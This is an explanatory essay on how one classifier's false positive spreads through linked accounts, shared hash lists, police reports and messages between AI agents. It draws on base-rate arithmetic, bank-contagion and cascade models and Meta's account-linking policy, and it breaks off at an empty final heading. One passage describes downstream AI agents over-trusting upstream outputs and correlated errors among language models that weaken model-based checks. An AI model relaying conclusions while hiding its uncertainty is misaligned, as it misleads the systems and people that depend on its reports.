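# How one classifier's error spreads across linked accounts, AI agents and services

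## How one wrong flag reaches other systems

Companies that run online services use software to search for fraud, spam, stolen accounts and abuse material, because they hold far more accounts and files than their staff could check. When the software flags something as suspect, other companies, police forces and automated programs often receive the flag, and some act on it without examining the evidence again. If the flag is wrong, each recipient that acts on it makes a further mistake.

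In an invented case, a swimming coach keeps a video of a children's class in an online storage account. Software at the storage company marks the video as sexual abuse material, and the company closes the account. It also adds a digital fingerprint of the file to a list that other companies read, and sends a report to the authorities. A second company, which hosts the swimming club's website, finds the same fingerprint among the club's files and bans the coach too. Some weeks later the report reaches a detective, who notices that two companies have banned the same person and takes this as corroboration, although nobody at either company has watched the video.

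### Scores, thresholds and rare offenders

A classifier is a program that sorts things into categories. Many classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1, and someone chooses a decision threshold, the score above which the program raises a flag. The flag marks a person, account, file or service as suspect. Google's *Thresholds and the Confusion Matrix* (2025), a page from a machine-learning course, gives the example of a spam filter. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter sends emails that score 0.51 and 0.99 to the spam folder, but with a threshold of 0.95 it sends only the one that scores 0.99.

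Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives, which are flags on something innocent, but it also lets more spam through. If the scores of spam and innocent items overlap, no threshold can eliminate both kinds of mistake.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how rare offenders are. Suppose a service has one million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to offenders, and its classifier flags 99% of the offenders and 1% of the innocent. It will correctly flag 990 accounts and wrongly flag 9,990, so about 91% of its flags will be wrong.

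- Of the 1,000 offenders, it flags 990 and misses 10.
- Of the 999,000 innocent account holders, it flags 9,990.

That makes 10,980 flags, of which 990 are correct. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is

$$\frac{990}{990 + 9{,}990} \approx 9\%.$$

About ten in every eleven flagged people are innocent. The classifier is 99 times more likely to flag an offender than an innocent person, but innocent people outnumber offenders 999 to 1. For half of the flags to be correct, it would have to be 999 times more likely to flag an offender. For 90% to be correct, it would have to be about 9,000 times more likely, which at the same catch rate allows roughly one wrong flag per 9,000 innocent accounts.

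People are bad at this calculation. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) retells a puzzle by Casscells and colleagues in which a disease affects one person in 1,000, a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, and somebody tests positive. The chance that this person is ill is about 2%, which is easier to see by counting people than by multiplying percentages. In every thousand people, one sick person and about 50 healthy ones test positive. In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made the same point about software that detects computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had a false alarm rate of around one in a hundred, as in the earlier example.

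Published accuracy figures often don't show what share of flags are correct. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tools that label defendants as "high-risk" for violence. According to the paper, the major validation studies typically report how well the scores rank people, but rarely report precision at the thresholds used in practice.

Real systems can do far better than 9%, at least on average. Meta's *Precision* explains that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reviewers re-examine samples of removed content to estimate what share of it really broke the rules. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put that share above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. By the end of the first half of 2026, the averages were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

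The 2025 report also stated that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both numbers describe the same mistakes. But a downstream system, meaning any system, organisation or agent that acts on a flag it did not produce, receives only the flagged items, not the billions of posts that Meta left alone. About one in ten of those flagged items was a mistake.

Even that figure is an average over very unequal categories. Meta's *False Positive Volume* notes that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, against fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement, and that the precision for spam should not be applied to violence. Suppose that 200 million spam removals are 92% correct and 8 million removals for some rarer offence are only 50% correct. Overall precision would still be just above 90%. Averages can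 also hide short periods with more errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025.

### The routes a flag can take

Five routes matter here.

- Linked accounts: a company that flags one account also acts against others that it treats as belonging with it, because they share a login, device, phone number, payment method or owner.
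- Shared lists: several organisations read the same store of flags, file fingerprints or account details, so an entry by one of them can set off action at all the others.
- Reports to authorities: companies send flagged material to the police or to a clearing house, and in the last quarter of 2025 Meta's apps alone sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States.
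- Dependence on a supplier: when a cloud host suspends a business, the customers of that business can lose their service as well, although nobody flagged them.
- Messages between AI agents: one program built on a language model hands its conclusion to another, which takes it as the starting point for its own work.

Whether an error dies out along these routes depends on how many other systems each receiving system triggers. Economists have studied the same question about failing banks.

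### Contagion and common failure

Two companies can wrongly ban the same person without sharing any information. Suppose the storage company and the web host in the coach's story had each bought the same classifier, and it had misread the same video for both of them. The coach would still have been banned twice over one innocent file.

In a common failure, several systems make the same error at once because they share a model, data or a supplier. In contagion, one system's error causes the next system's error. For example, suppa web host wrongly bans a user whom another company has also wrongly flagged. If the host would have banned the user even without a connection between the two companies, the ban is a common failure rather than contagion.

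Safety engineers make the same distinction for oil platforms and power grids. *Common Cause Failures and Cascading Failures*, by Xie, Lundteigen and Liu, contrasts faults that appear together because of a shared cause with a chain reaction that begins in one component. *Safety barriers against common cause failure and cascading failure*, a literature review, concludes that barriers against common causes have to remove whatever couples the components to the same cause, while barriers against cascades have to interrupt the path from one component to the next. *Failure dependence and cascading failures*, by Zhao, Cai and colleagues, points out that dependent components may perform worse when a neighbour fails, without failing themselves.

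A system that receives a flag can prevent contagion by waiting, or by checking evidence of its own, before it acts. This does little against common failure if that evidence comes from the same model. Preventing common failure requires a different model, different data or a human reviewer.

The service with a million accounts could have a checker, as accurate as the original classifier, confirm every flag. If the checker's mistakes are independent of the classifier's, it wrongly confirms 1% of the 9,990 false positives. That leaves about 100 false positives alongside 980 offenders, and precision rises from 9% to 91%. If the checker runs the same model on the same data, it confirms all 9,990 and precision stays at 9%. A checker that repeats just one in ten of the classifier's mistakes raises precision only to about 50%.

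In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 language models make the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not be reliable checks on each other.

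*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in forecasts. On 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although some of the models' answers may reflect outcomes already in their training data. None of this evidence comes from abuse classifiers, but it suggests that buying from a different supplier doesn't guarantee an independent second opinion, and that a company would have to test for independence.

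Sharing one classifier across platforms can affect how many people are left without an account, because no platform has a fixed number of accounts to hand out and keeping one person out doesn't let another in. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) make a reasonable case that shared algorithms do less harm than people fear, using the example of employers who all rank applicants with one algorithm. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people are left without one as if every employer had used a different algorithm. But they accept that this changes if each firm takes everybody who scores above a fixed threshold, which is much more like how bans work.

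So consider ten services that each wrongly flag 1% of innocent people and ban whomever they flag.

| Arrangement | Innocent people who lose at least one account | Innocent people who lose all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent classifiers, no sharing of flags | 9.6% | practically nobody |
| One classifier that all ten services use on the same material | 1% | 1% |
| Ten independent classifiers, and every service copies every ban | 9.6% | 9.6% |

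A shared classifier concentrates the damage on fewer people, who are then shut out of every service. Copying flags without checking them shuts out even more people this way, because each service imports the mistakes of the other nine. Real services fall somewhere in between, since they copy some flags and check some of what they copy.

### What a flag loses on the way

A system that receives flags could check them more sensibly if it knew how doubtful each one was. Applying the threshold usually discards that information. In Google's spam example, the emails that scored 0.51 and 0.99 carry the same label once they are in the spam folder.

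*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this loss in AI agents "interface collapse". In the paper's example, an agent must choose one of three search queries. In one case it gives its top choice a probability of 95%. In another, the three stand at 36%, 34% and 30%. The agent passes on only the top choice, so the next program receives the same query in both cases and cannot tell a firm decision from a near tie. The paper calls it "confidence laundering" when the receiver then relies on the output more than the sender had reason to.

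Much of the damage comes from the format of the message. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes uncertainty as passing between a model and a tool only through the variables exposed at the boundary between them. If a shared list has columns only for a file's fingerprint and the type of offence, it has no place to record that the score was 0.51, the image was blurred and no human had looked at it.

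The reason for a flag can be lost in the same way, which matters because the receiver may apply a different rule from the sender. According to a document of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, NCMEC passed 205,728 reports to the German federal police, who judged 106,353 of them, a little over half, to be relevant under German criminal law. The others were not necessarily false positives, because a report can describe a file correctly without describing a crime in the country that receives it.

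Sending the score along with the flag would help somewhat. When Shi and colleagues gave downstream models a signal of the upstream model's uncertainty, every model they tested became less overconfident. In a separate experiment with a small model that answered questions from web searches, they compared ways of telling a downstream program how uncertain each answer was. A numerical score or a written description recovered part of the missing information, and data from the model's internal state recovered more. Using that data requires access to the sender's model internals, which one company will rarely give another.

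A score alone also doesn't explain why the sender was unsure, and a score of 0.9 means little to a receiver who doesn't know how often flags with that score are correct. The receiver therefore needs provenance too, a record of where a flag came from and what evidence it rests on. With that record, the detective in the coach's case could have seen that both bans came from one classifier's classification of one video, and counted them as a single piece of evidence.

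### Pausing and undoing

A circuit breaker is a rule or mechanism that pauses, limits or stops the automatic actions that follow from a flag. For example, the web host might require an employee to open the file before it bans anyone based on another company's list entry. Such a rule works without anyone knowing in advance which flags are wrong, so it also delays action on correct ones. That delay can be harmful when the material is dangerous.

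A reversal means withdrawing a flag and undoing what others did because of it. Returning the coach's account is only part of this. The fingerprint also has to come off the list, the web host has to lift its ban, and the police have to close their file. The storage company may not even know that the web host acted.

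## What models of bank failure say about spreading errors

When a bank can't repay its debts, the banks that lent to it lose money, and some of them may then be unable to repay their own debts. Economists and network scientists have built models of this process to find out why most failures stay isolated and a few bring down much of a banking system. The same models can describe how a wrong flag moves between companies if they are adjusted for the differences between a flag and a debt, one of which reverses a main result about banks.

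### Working out who can pay

What a bank can pay depends on what other banks pay it, and their payments may in turn depend on its own. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to solve for all the payments at once. Each bank pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has:

$$p = \min(\bar{p},\ \Pi^{\top} p + e)$$

Every symbol except $\Pi$ stands for a list with one number per bank.

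- $p$ is what each bank actually pays in total.
- $\bar{p}$ is what each bank owes in total.
- $\Pi$ is a table of shares. Its entry $\Pi_{ij}$ is the fraction of bank $i$'s debts that it owes to bank $j$.
- $\Pi^{\top} p$ is what each bank receives from the others. The symbol $\top$ flips the table, so that it adds up payments by receiver instead of by payer.
- $e$ is the money that each bank has from outside the network, such as mortgage repayments.

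*Optimal Clearing Payments in a Financial Contagion Model* (Calafiore, Fracastoro and Proskurnikov, 2021) describes the three rules that the equation combines. A bank pays no more than it has. Its shareholders get nothing until it has paid its debts in full. If it can't pay in full, it pays every creditor the same fraction of what it owes them.

Suppose bank A owes B 100, B owes C 100, and C owes its depositors 100. After a fraud, A has only 40. B has 30 from outside the network, and C has 50.

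- A pays B 40, which is 60 short.
- B now has 30 + 40 = 70 and pays all of it to C, which is 30 short.
- C has 50 + 70 = 120 and pays its depositors in full, with 20 left over.

The shortfall shrinks from 60 to 30 to nothing because B and C each have spare money, called a buffer. The contagion stops at C because C's buffer of 50 is larger than the loss that reaches it.

In a chain like this, one can start with A and calculate each bank's payments in order. When debts run in circles there is no first bank, so the standard method starts by assuming that every bank pays in full. It then finds the banks that couldn't, reduces their payments, and repeats until the payments stop changing. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a solution always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one.

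Calafiore and colleagues show that the equation can have several solutions only if some group of banks is cut off from the rest of the network and from outside money. Suppose two banks owe each other 100 and have nothing else. If both pay, each receives the money it needs to pay the other, but if neither pays, neither has any money. Both outcomes satisfy the equation, as does any outcome in which both banks pay the same part of what they owe. Similarly, if two companies each keep a user banned only because the other does, their rules would also allow neither to ban the user.

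The model assumes that money moves faster than it would in a real crisis. Amini, Cao and Sulem (2021), in *Limit Theorems for Default Contagion and Systemic Risk*, object that debts are unlikely to settle instantly, and that nobody knows during a crisis how much creditors will recover. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the recovery rate was around 8%. Many models of contagion therefore leave out the payments and track only which banks have failed.

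### When one failure is enough to cause the next

*A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) describes a network whose members are either off or on. A member switches on once the share of its neighbours that are on reaches its threshold, and it never switches back. Watts was thinking of fads, riots and power cuts as well as markets.

A member with a 20% threshold and four neighbours switches on as soon as one neighbour does, because one in four is 25%. With ten neighbours, it switches on only once two of them have. Watts called members "vulnerable" if a single neighbour can switch them on, and showed that a small disturbance can grow very large only if the vulnerable members form a connected group that makes up a substantial part of the network.

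Whether an innovation spreads may therefore depend less on who starts it than on how the early adopters around them are connected. Likewise, how far a wrong flag spreads may depend less on which company raised it than on whether the companies that will act on a single flag pass flags to each other. Watts found that a network is more prone to large cascades when its members' thresholds vary more, so an industry's average level of caution could be misleading.

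Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, turned this into a model of banks. A bank survives as long as

$$\varphi_i < \frac{K_i}{A_i^{IB}}$$

where $\varphi_i$ is the share of its borrowers within the network that have defaulted, $K_i$ is its capital buffer (its assets minus its liabilities) and $A_i^{IB}$ is the total that it has lent to other banks. This form of the rule assumes that a bank's loans to other banks are all the same size, that it recovers nothing from a borrower that defaults, and that the prices of its other assets hold steady.

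In the benchmark model, a bank has 20% of its assets in loans to other banks and a buffer of 4%, so it fails once a fifth of its borrowers default. A bank with five or fewer borrowers therefore fails after one default, while a bank with ten fails after two.

Contagion can spread across a large network if

$$\frac{1}{z}\sum_{j,k} j\,k\,v_j\,p_{jk} > 1.$$

Here $p_{jk}$ is the fraction of banks that have $j$ borrowers and $k$ lenders within the network, $v_j$ is the chance that a bank with $j$ borrowers is vulnerable to a single default, and $z$ is the average number of borrowers per bank. The factor $j$ appears because a bank with more borrowers is more likely to have lent to whichever bank has just failed. The factor $k$ appears because a bank that fails harms all $k$ of its lenders.

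The left side of the condition acts as the reproduction number, R, which for banks is the average number of further vulnerable banks that one vulnerable bank's failure brings down. Successive rounds of failures tend to shrink if R is below 1 and can grow if it is above 1. Watts's version has $k(k-1)$ in place of $jk$ because influence in that network runs both ways along each link, and the link through which a disturbance arrived can't pass it on to anyone new.

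With the benchmark figures and links placed at random, the formula gives these values:

| Average number of borrowers per bank | R |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.3 |

When banks have very few links, a failure cannot spread far. R rises as links multiply, but eventually each loan is so small compared with the lender's buffer that hardly any bank is vulnerable to a single default, and R falls below 1 again. Contagion is therefore possible only at intermediate numbers of links, where R is above 1.

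For each average number of borrowers per bank, Gai and Kapadia generated 1,000 random networks of 1,000 banks and made one bank fail in each. They counted a run as contagion if more than 5% of the banks defaulted. Contagion was most common when banks had between three and four borrowers on average, occurring in about 80% of runs. With more than eight, it never occurred in more than five of the 1,000 runs, but whenever it did, every bank in the network failed.

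Those rare collapses show a limit of R, which describes only the start of an outbreak, when hardly any bank has lent to two failed banks. If contagion spreads anyway, banks that could have survived one default face several, and the links that used to protect them now bring them losses. Gai and Kapadia call such systems "robust-yet-fragile" and warn that a network that has survived large shocks in the past may not survive the next one.

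Kobayashi (2014), in *A model of financial contagion with variable asset returns may be replaced*, gives some reason to think that balance-sheet models can be useful for organisations whose problem isn't money. Kobayashi simulated 1,000 banks with detailed balance sheets and fluctuating assets, then replaced this model with one that gave each bank only a threshold of the kind Watts used. With suitably chosen thresholds, the simple model reproduced how often crises occurred and how large they were. So the spread depends on how much bad news from its neighbours each member can take before it gives way, and a company that receives flags has a threshold of that kind too.

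### Dense networks, small losses and large ones

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, asked how the best arrangement of a network depends on the size of the first loss. In the simplest version of their model there are $n$ identical banks. In normal times each earns $a$ and must first pay $v$ to outside creditors, such as depositors, which leaves $a - v$ to spare. One bank then suffers a loss. The results change when that loss passes

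$$\epsilon^{*} = n(a - v),$$

which is all the spare money in the system added together.

This example assumes ten banks with 5 to spare each, so the threshold is 50. It also assumes that their debts to each other are large enough to pass the losses on. The table shows how many banks default, including the one that suffered the loss.

| Who owes money to whom | Loss of 42 | Loss of 60 |
|---|---|---|
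| Every bank owes the other nine equally | 1 | 10 |
| Each bank owes only the next one, in a ring | 8 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five, with equal debts inside each group | 5 | 5 |

In the first arrangement, the bank hit by the loss absorbs 5 of the 42 and passes on 37. Each of the nine others loses about 4.1, which its buffer covers. In the ring, one bank takes the whole 37 and passes 32 to the next, and so on until the loss has used up eight buffers.

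When the loss is 60, the fully connected network does no better than the ring, because each of the nine other banks would have to absorb 6.1 and has a buffer of only 5. The separate groups now do best, because the loss can't leave the group where it began. Depositors and other outside creditors of the failed banks bear the part of the loss that exceeds the group's buffers.

Acemoglu and colleagues proved this in general. The fully connected network is the safest below the threshold, but above it every bank in that network defaults, and a network with only weak ties between its parts is safer. Glasserman and Young's survey of this field describes the same trade-off, in which connections spread out each firm's risk but also let shocks travel between firms.

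The argument for separate groups applies easily to flags. If two groups of companies never exchange flags, a false positive in one can't cause a ban in the other, although a classifier that both groups use could still make the same mistake twice. The argument for dense connections depends on dividing a loss among banks, but sharing a flag among companies doesn't divide it.

### How far a flag can spread

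Suppose that each system that acts on a flag passes it to 8 others, and that 20% of those act on it and pass it on in turn. Then

$$R = 8 \times 0.20 = 1.6.$$

On average, one system leads to 1.6 more in the first round, 2.56 in the second and about 4.1 in the third. The tenth round adds an average of about 110 new systems, as long as enough remain that haven't yet seen the flag.

Even when R is above 1, some flags die out by chance, so two identical mistakes can end very differently. If each of the eight recipients decides independently, there is a 17% chance that none of them passes the flag on and it stops at once. Other flags spread a little further before they stop. Altogether, about 30% die out and about 70% keep spreading.

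Now suppose that human review stops three quarters of the onward actions. Only 5% of recipients act and pass the flag on, so R is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4. The expected number of systems is the sum of the rounds,

$$1 + 0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.4} \approx 1.7,$$

including the first one. Most of the time, nobody passes the flag on at all.

Less strict review can still prevent a large cascade. Stopping 37.5% of the onward actions brings R from 1.6 down to 1, and stopping more makes the outbreaks smaller. But the share that review must stop grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each system sent its flags to 100 others instead of 8, R would start at 20, and review would have to stop 95% of the actions.

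The average number of links per company can hide most of the danger. If nine in ten companies receive flags from 2 others and send them to 2, while one in ten receives from 62 and sends to 62, the average is still 8. But a flag is 31 times as likely to reach each highly connected company, which then sends it to 31 times as many others. This is why Gai and Kapadia's formula multiplies $j$ by $k$. With the same 20% chance of acting, R rises from 1.6 to 9.7. Even if review stops three quarters of the actions, R is 2.4, so the flag can still spread widely.

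In that network, it would make sense to put the reviewers at the hubs. If hubs checked every flag properly before passing it on, and ordinary companies kept acting on 20% of the flags they received, R would be about 0.1, all of it from the ordinary companies.

R also counts only systems that pass the flag on, but systems that don't can still do a person a lot of harm. Suppose 500 companies read one shared list, ban everyone on it and tell nobody else. None of those bans causes another, so R is zero for each company, but the person has still lost 500 accounts. A measure of harm has to count systems that don't pass the flag on separately.

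### Where flags and debts differ

If a bank fails and can't repay 100 that it owes equally to ten lenders, each lender loses 10. But when a company sends a flag to other companies, each one receives the whole flag, no matter how many companies receive it.

In Gai and Kapadia's model, R eventually falls as connections increase, because a bank with many borrowers loses little when one defaults. A company that bans a user whenever any of its sources flags them lacks this protection, however many sources it has. For such companies, R keeps rising with every new connection, so adding connections never makes the network safe again. In this respect, a flag spreads more like a disease. Gai and Kapadia note that in most models of epidemics, more contacts simply create more channels for infection.

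A company could restore some of the protection by acting only when a certain share of its sources flag the same person. Watts used a share of neighbours, rather than a number, because any one signal matters less to somebody who receives many. If a company has twenty sources and requires a quarter of them to agree, it needs five flags, so a single false positive can't make it act. But it will also ignore a correct flag from the only source that saw the offence, and the rule works only if the five flags don't all have the same origin.

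Gai and Kapadia point out that a bank has no choice about whether it defaults. It fails when its money runs out, and it has to raise more capital to get a larger buffer. A company that receives a flag can decide how to respond, so its buffer is partly a matter of policy. It can wait a day, ask for the evidence, or restrict an account instead of closing it. This makes mistaken flags somewhat easier to contain than bank failures, although checking evidence takes staff and waiting leaves real offenders active for longer.

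In these models, every failure also counts as a loss, so less contagion is always better. But correct flags spread along the same routes as false ones, and companies share flags because they want the correct ones to spread. If reviewers stop 75% of all actions at random, R falls to 0.4 for correct and false flags alike. Review is more useful when reviewers can tell the two apart. If they stopped 75% of the actions based on false flags but only 10% of those based on correct flags, R would be 0.4 for the false ones and about 1.4 for the correct ones.

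Flags also differ from defaults because they can be withdrawn. A default is a fact about a bank's money, while a flag is a judgement that may have been wrong from the start. In the threshold models, a member that has failed stays failed, and none of the models above describes how a withdrawal spreads. There is no reason to expect it to spread as well as the flag did, since a ban may trigger automatically while lifting one needs a person to act. Even if each system forwarded corrections 80% of the time, the fourth system in a chain would receive one only about half the time.

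Banks can also harm each other without lending to each other. When a failed bank's assets go on sale, their price falls, and every bank that holds similar assets becomes poorer. Gai and Kapadia added this to their model and found that it made outbreaks larger. Their benchmark bank has 80% of its assets outside the network and a buffer worth 4% of its total assets, so a 5% fall in the price of those outside assets would wipe out the buffer. Ritter (2019), in *Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks*, separates these forced sales from what the previous section called a common failure, in which banks own similar assets and suffer the same initial shock.

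Human reviewers could come under similar pressure. Suppose a burst of flags leaves them so little time per case that they stop only 30% of onward actions instead of 75%. In the example with eight recipients, R would rise from 0.4 to about 1.1. Unrelated flags would also spread more easily, because they wait in the same queue.

### Following those who decided first

Companies can also repeat a mistake while reasoning well. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described how this happens through informational cascades in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*. In a cascade, people see what others did before them, and it becomes sensible for each of them to do the same, whatever their own information suggests. Abhijit Banerjee published a closely related model of herd behaviour the same year.

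Suppose a series of companies decide, one after another, whether to ban a user. Before any investigation, the user is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each company investigates privately and reaches the right verdict 70% of the time. It can see what the earlier companies decided but not why, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, it goes with its own verdict.

1. The first company has only its own verdict, which is guilty, so it bans the user.
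2. The second company also reaches a guilty verdict and bans the user. Had its verdict been innocent, the evidence would have been balanced and it would have left the account alone, so its ban reveals its verdict to everyone.
3. The third company reaches a verdict of innocent. This cancels one of the two guilty verdicts, but one remains, which makes guilt 70% likely. The company bans the user against its own finding.
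4. The fourth company can learn nothing from the third one's ban, which would have happened either way. It is therefore in exactly the same position as the third, and so is every company after it.

A hundred bans would then rest on two verdicts, and the verdicts of the other 98 companies would never become known. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, describes the result as a complete blockage of learning.

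For an innocent user, the chance that the first two companies both get it wrong is 9%, and the chance that both get it right is 49%. Otherwise their decisions cancel out and the third company starts afresh. About 16% of innocent users (9 out of every 58) therefore eventually face a cascade of bans. This is better than the 30% error rate of a company working alone. But a mistake by a company working alone loses the user one account, while in a cascade nearly every company makes the same mistake about the same person. If a hundred companies pooled their private judgments and followed the majority, they would almost never ban an innocent user.

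Such cascades are also easy to break, which Bikhchandani and colleagues used to help explain sudden changes in fashion. If one company published an equally reliable finding of innocence, it would cancel one of the two guilty verdicts behind the cascade. The next company whose own verdict was innocent would then find the evidence balanced and leave the account alone. One piece of new evidence may therefore be enough to end even a long series of bans, which is encouraging for anyone trying to correct a false positive.

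However, that depends on everyone knowing how little evidence supports the bans. In the model, each company works out that the third ban and all later ones added no information. A real company that sees a hundred bans may well treat them as a hundred separate findings.

### Counting the same flag twice

The size of that mistake is easy to calculate with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. In the earlier example of a service with a million accounts, the odds that any given account belonged to an offender were 1 to 999, and a flag was 99 times more likely for an offender than for an innocent person. To update the odds, one multiplies them by 99:

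$$\frac{1}{999} \times 99 \approx 0.099, \quad \text{a probability of about } 9\%.$$

Now a second company receives the flag together with the first company's estimate of 9%. It treats the flag as fresh evidence and multiplies by 99 again:

$$0.099 \times 99 \approx 9.8, \quad \text{a probability of about } 91\%.$$

Nobody has learned anything new about the account, so the true probability of guilt is still 9%. Of every hundred people the second company is 91% sure are guilty, about 91 are innocent. If a third company repeated the mistake, it would reach odds of about 970 to 1, or 99.9% confidence.

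What makes this hard to spot is that the same calculation would have been correct if the second company had run a check of its own, as accurate as the classifier and with independent errors. The right multiplier for a second flag is

$$\frac{\text{chance of a second flag if the person is an offender}}{\text{chance of a second flag if the person is innocent}},$$

given in both cases that the first flag already exists. For an independent check, this is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. For a copy, it is 1, because a copy of the flag arrives whether the person is guilty or not. Most real second opinions probably fall in between. For the earlier checker that repeated one in ten of the classifier's mistakes, it is about 10.

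The second company can't choose the right multiplier from the flag alone, because a copied flag may look identical to an independent one. It needs to know where each flag originated so that it can count flags from the same origin only once.

Double counting can also be circular. Suppose the storage company in the swimming coach's case sees the web host's ban and takes it as confirmation of its own suspicion. Each company now appears to have outside support, but the two bans depend on each other, like the two banks that could each pay only if the other did. If an employee at the storage company later watches the video and rejects the classification, the web host's ban is still in the coach's file as a separate reason for suspicion. To clear the coach, somebody has to work out that this ban came from the same video and remove it too.

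## Bans that spread to linked accounts at Meta and Google

A flag on one Meta or Google account can close several others, because both companies try to work out which accounts belong together. Meta runs Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp, and Google runs Gmail, YouTube and many other services. Some users say Meta withdrew a flag but left a linked account disabled, although a single company should find such a mistake easy to undo because it holds the records of every ban involved.

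### Why companies link accounts

Banning an account does little to stop a person who can open another one. DRF, a digital rights group, complained in *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026) that offenders keep returning to Meta's services with new accounts. It sent the complaint to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions.

Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues point out in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts per second, while a human review of each one is expensive. They accept that platforms may have to ban such accounts in bulk. For established accounts run by people, they would ideally have a human review every permanent ban.

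Banning a user's linked accounts can protect the people that user targets. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) concerns an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. In 2025, Meta permanently disabled the account along with the user's other accounts, two of which had also targeted her. If Meta had closed only the main account, the user could have kept targeting her from the others. The Board upheld the ban on the main account.

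Under its *Account Integrity* policy, Meta may disable an account that has the same owner as a disabled one, was created to get around a ban, or shows "close linkage" with a network of rule-breaking accounts. The policy also covers pages, groups and advertising accounts, so someone can lose their business's page or advertising account because of a decision about their personal profile.

The same-owner rule applies whenever Meta has disabled the first account, even if it did so because of a false positive.

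Meta's policy doesn't list the signals that the company uses to link accounts, and publishing them would help offenders avoid detection. These are some obvious candidates, all of which innocent people can share:

| Shared detail | Why it suggests a single owner | How innocent people come to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Somebody has connected the accounts | An employee manages a shop's page through a personal account |
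| Device | One machine often runs many fake accounts | A family shares a tablet |
| Phone number | New numbers cost money, so offenders reuse them | A phone company gives an old number to a new customer |
| Payment method | A card is harder to replace than a username | A parent pays for a child's subscription |

A ban on a linked account can be wrong because the initial ban was wrong or because the two accounts have different owners. Suppose that 90% of a company's initial bans are correct, and that 80% of the account pairs it links have the same owner. If it automatically bans every linked account, only about 72% of those further bans will hit an offender (0.9 × 0.8), assuming that the two kinds of mistake are independent and that the wrongly linked people are innocent. If it then bans the accounts linked to those, and the links are equally accurate, the figure falls to about 58%.

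A company can avoid much of this by using links only to choose which accounts to review. In the journalist's case, two of the linked accounts contained evidence of their own. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with a linked account still has to decide whether the same person owns it, but at least knows that the link is the only reason for the ban.

### How suspicion spreads between accounts

Some systems treat accounts as points in a network and raise the suspicion score of any account linked to suspicious ones, without needing to decide who owns it. Computer scientists call this label spreading or label propagation. It relies on linked accounts usually being alike, which is a good assumption for a thousand spam accounts on one machine but a poor one for a family's accounts.

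The following rule is only an illustration, since neither Meta nor Google has said that it uses one like it. Each account has a prior, which is the score that its own behaviour would earn. Its final score is half its prior plus half the average score of its neighbours:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{prior} + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{average of neighbours' scores}.$$

A mother's account has a prior of 0.02, and its only link is to her daughter's account, which the company has flagged and given a score of 1. The mother's score is

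$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.02 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 0.51.$$

If the company bans accounts that score above 0.5, it bans her. But if she also has links to unsuspicious accounts that each score 0.02, her own score falls quickly:

| Accounts linked to the mother's | Average of their scores | Her score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her daughter's | 1 | 0.51 | Ban |
| Her daughter's and one other | 0.51 | 0.27 | No ban |
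| Her daughter's and three others | 0.27 | 0.14 | No ban |

The mother behaves the same way in all three rows. In the first, her account is "vulnerable", Watts's term for a network member whose state a single neighbour can change. New accounts and second accounts are likely to be vulnerable because they have few links.

Averaging also lets offenders hide. An offender who links an account to three innocent ones lowers its score from 0.51 to 0.14, just as the mother did. A company could prevent this by using the highest neighbouring score instead of the average, but then the mother would score 0.51 however many innocent accounts she was linked to.

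The score the company records for a banned account also affects any new account linked to it. Suppose the mother opens a new account, which also has a prior of 0.02 and whose only link is to her banned one. If the old account keeps its score of 0.51, the new one scores about 0.27 and is not banned. If the company treats the ban as proof and raises the old account's score to 1, the new account scores 0.51 and is banned too. If the company keeps treating bans as proof, the same can happen to every later account in a chain of such links, however long.

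Recording bans as proof can reverse a correction. Suppose a reviewer clears the daughter, whose prior is also 0.02, but the mother's account still has a score of 1. Her account now has one neighbour, with a score of 1, so the daughter's account scores 0.51 and the company bans her again. To clear either of them permanently, the company has to recalculate both scores without treating the mother's ban as evidence.

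### Meta's bans in 2025 and 2026

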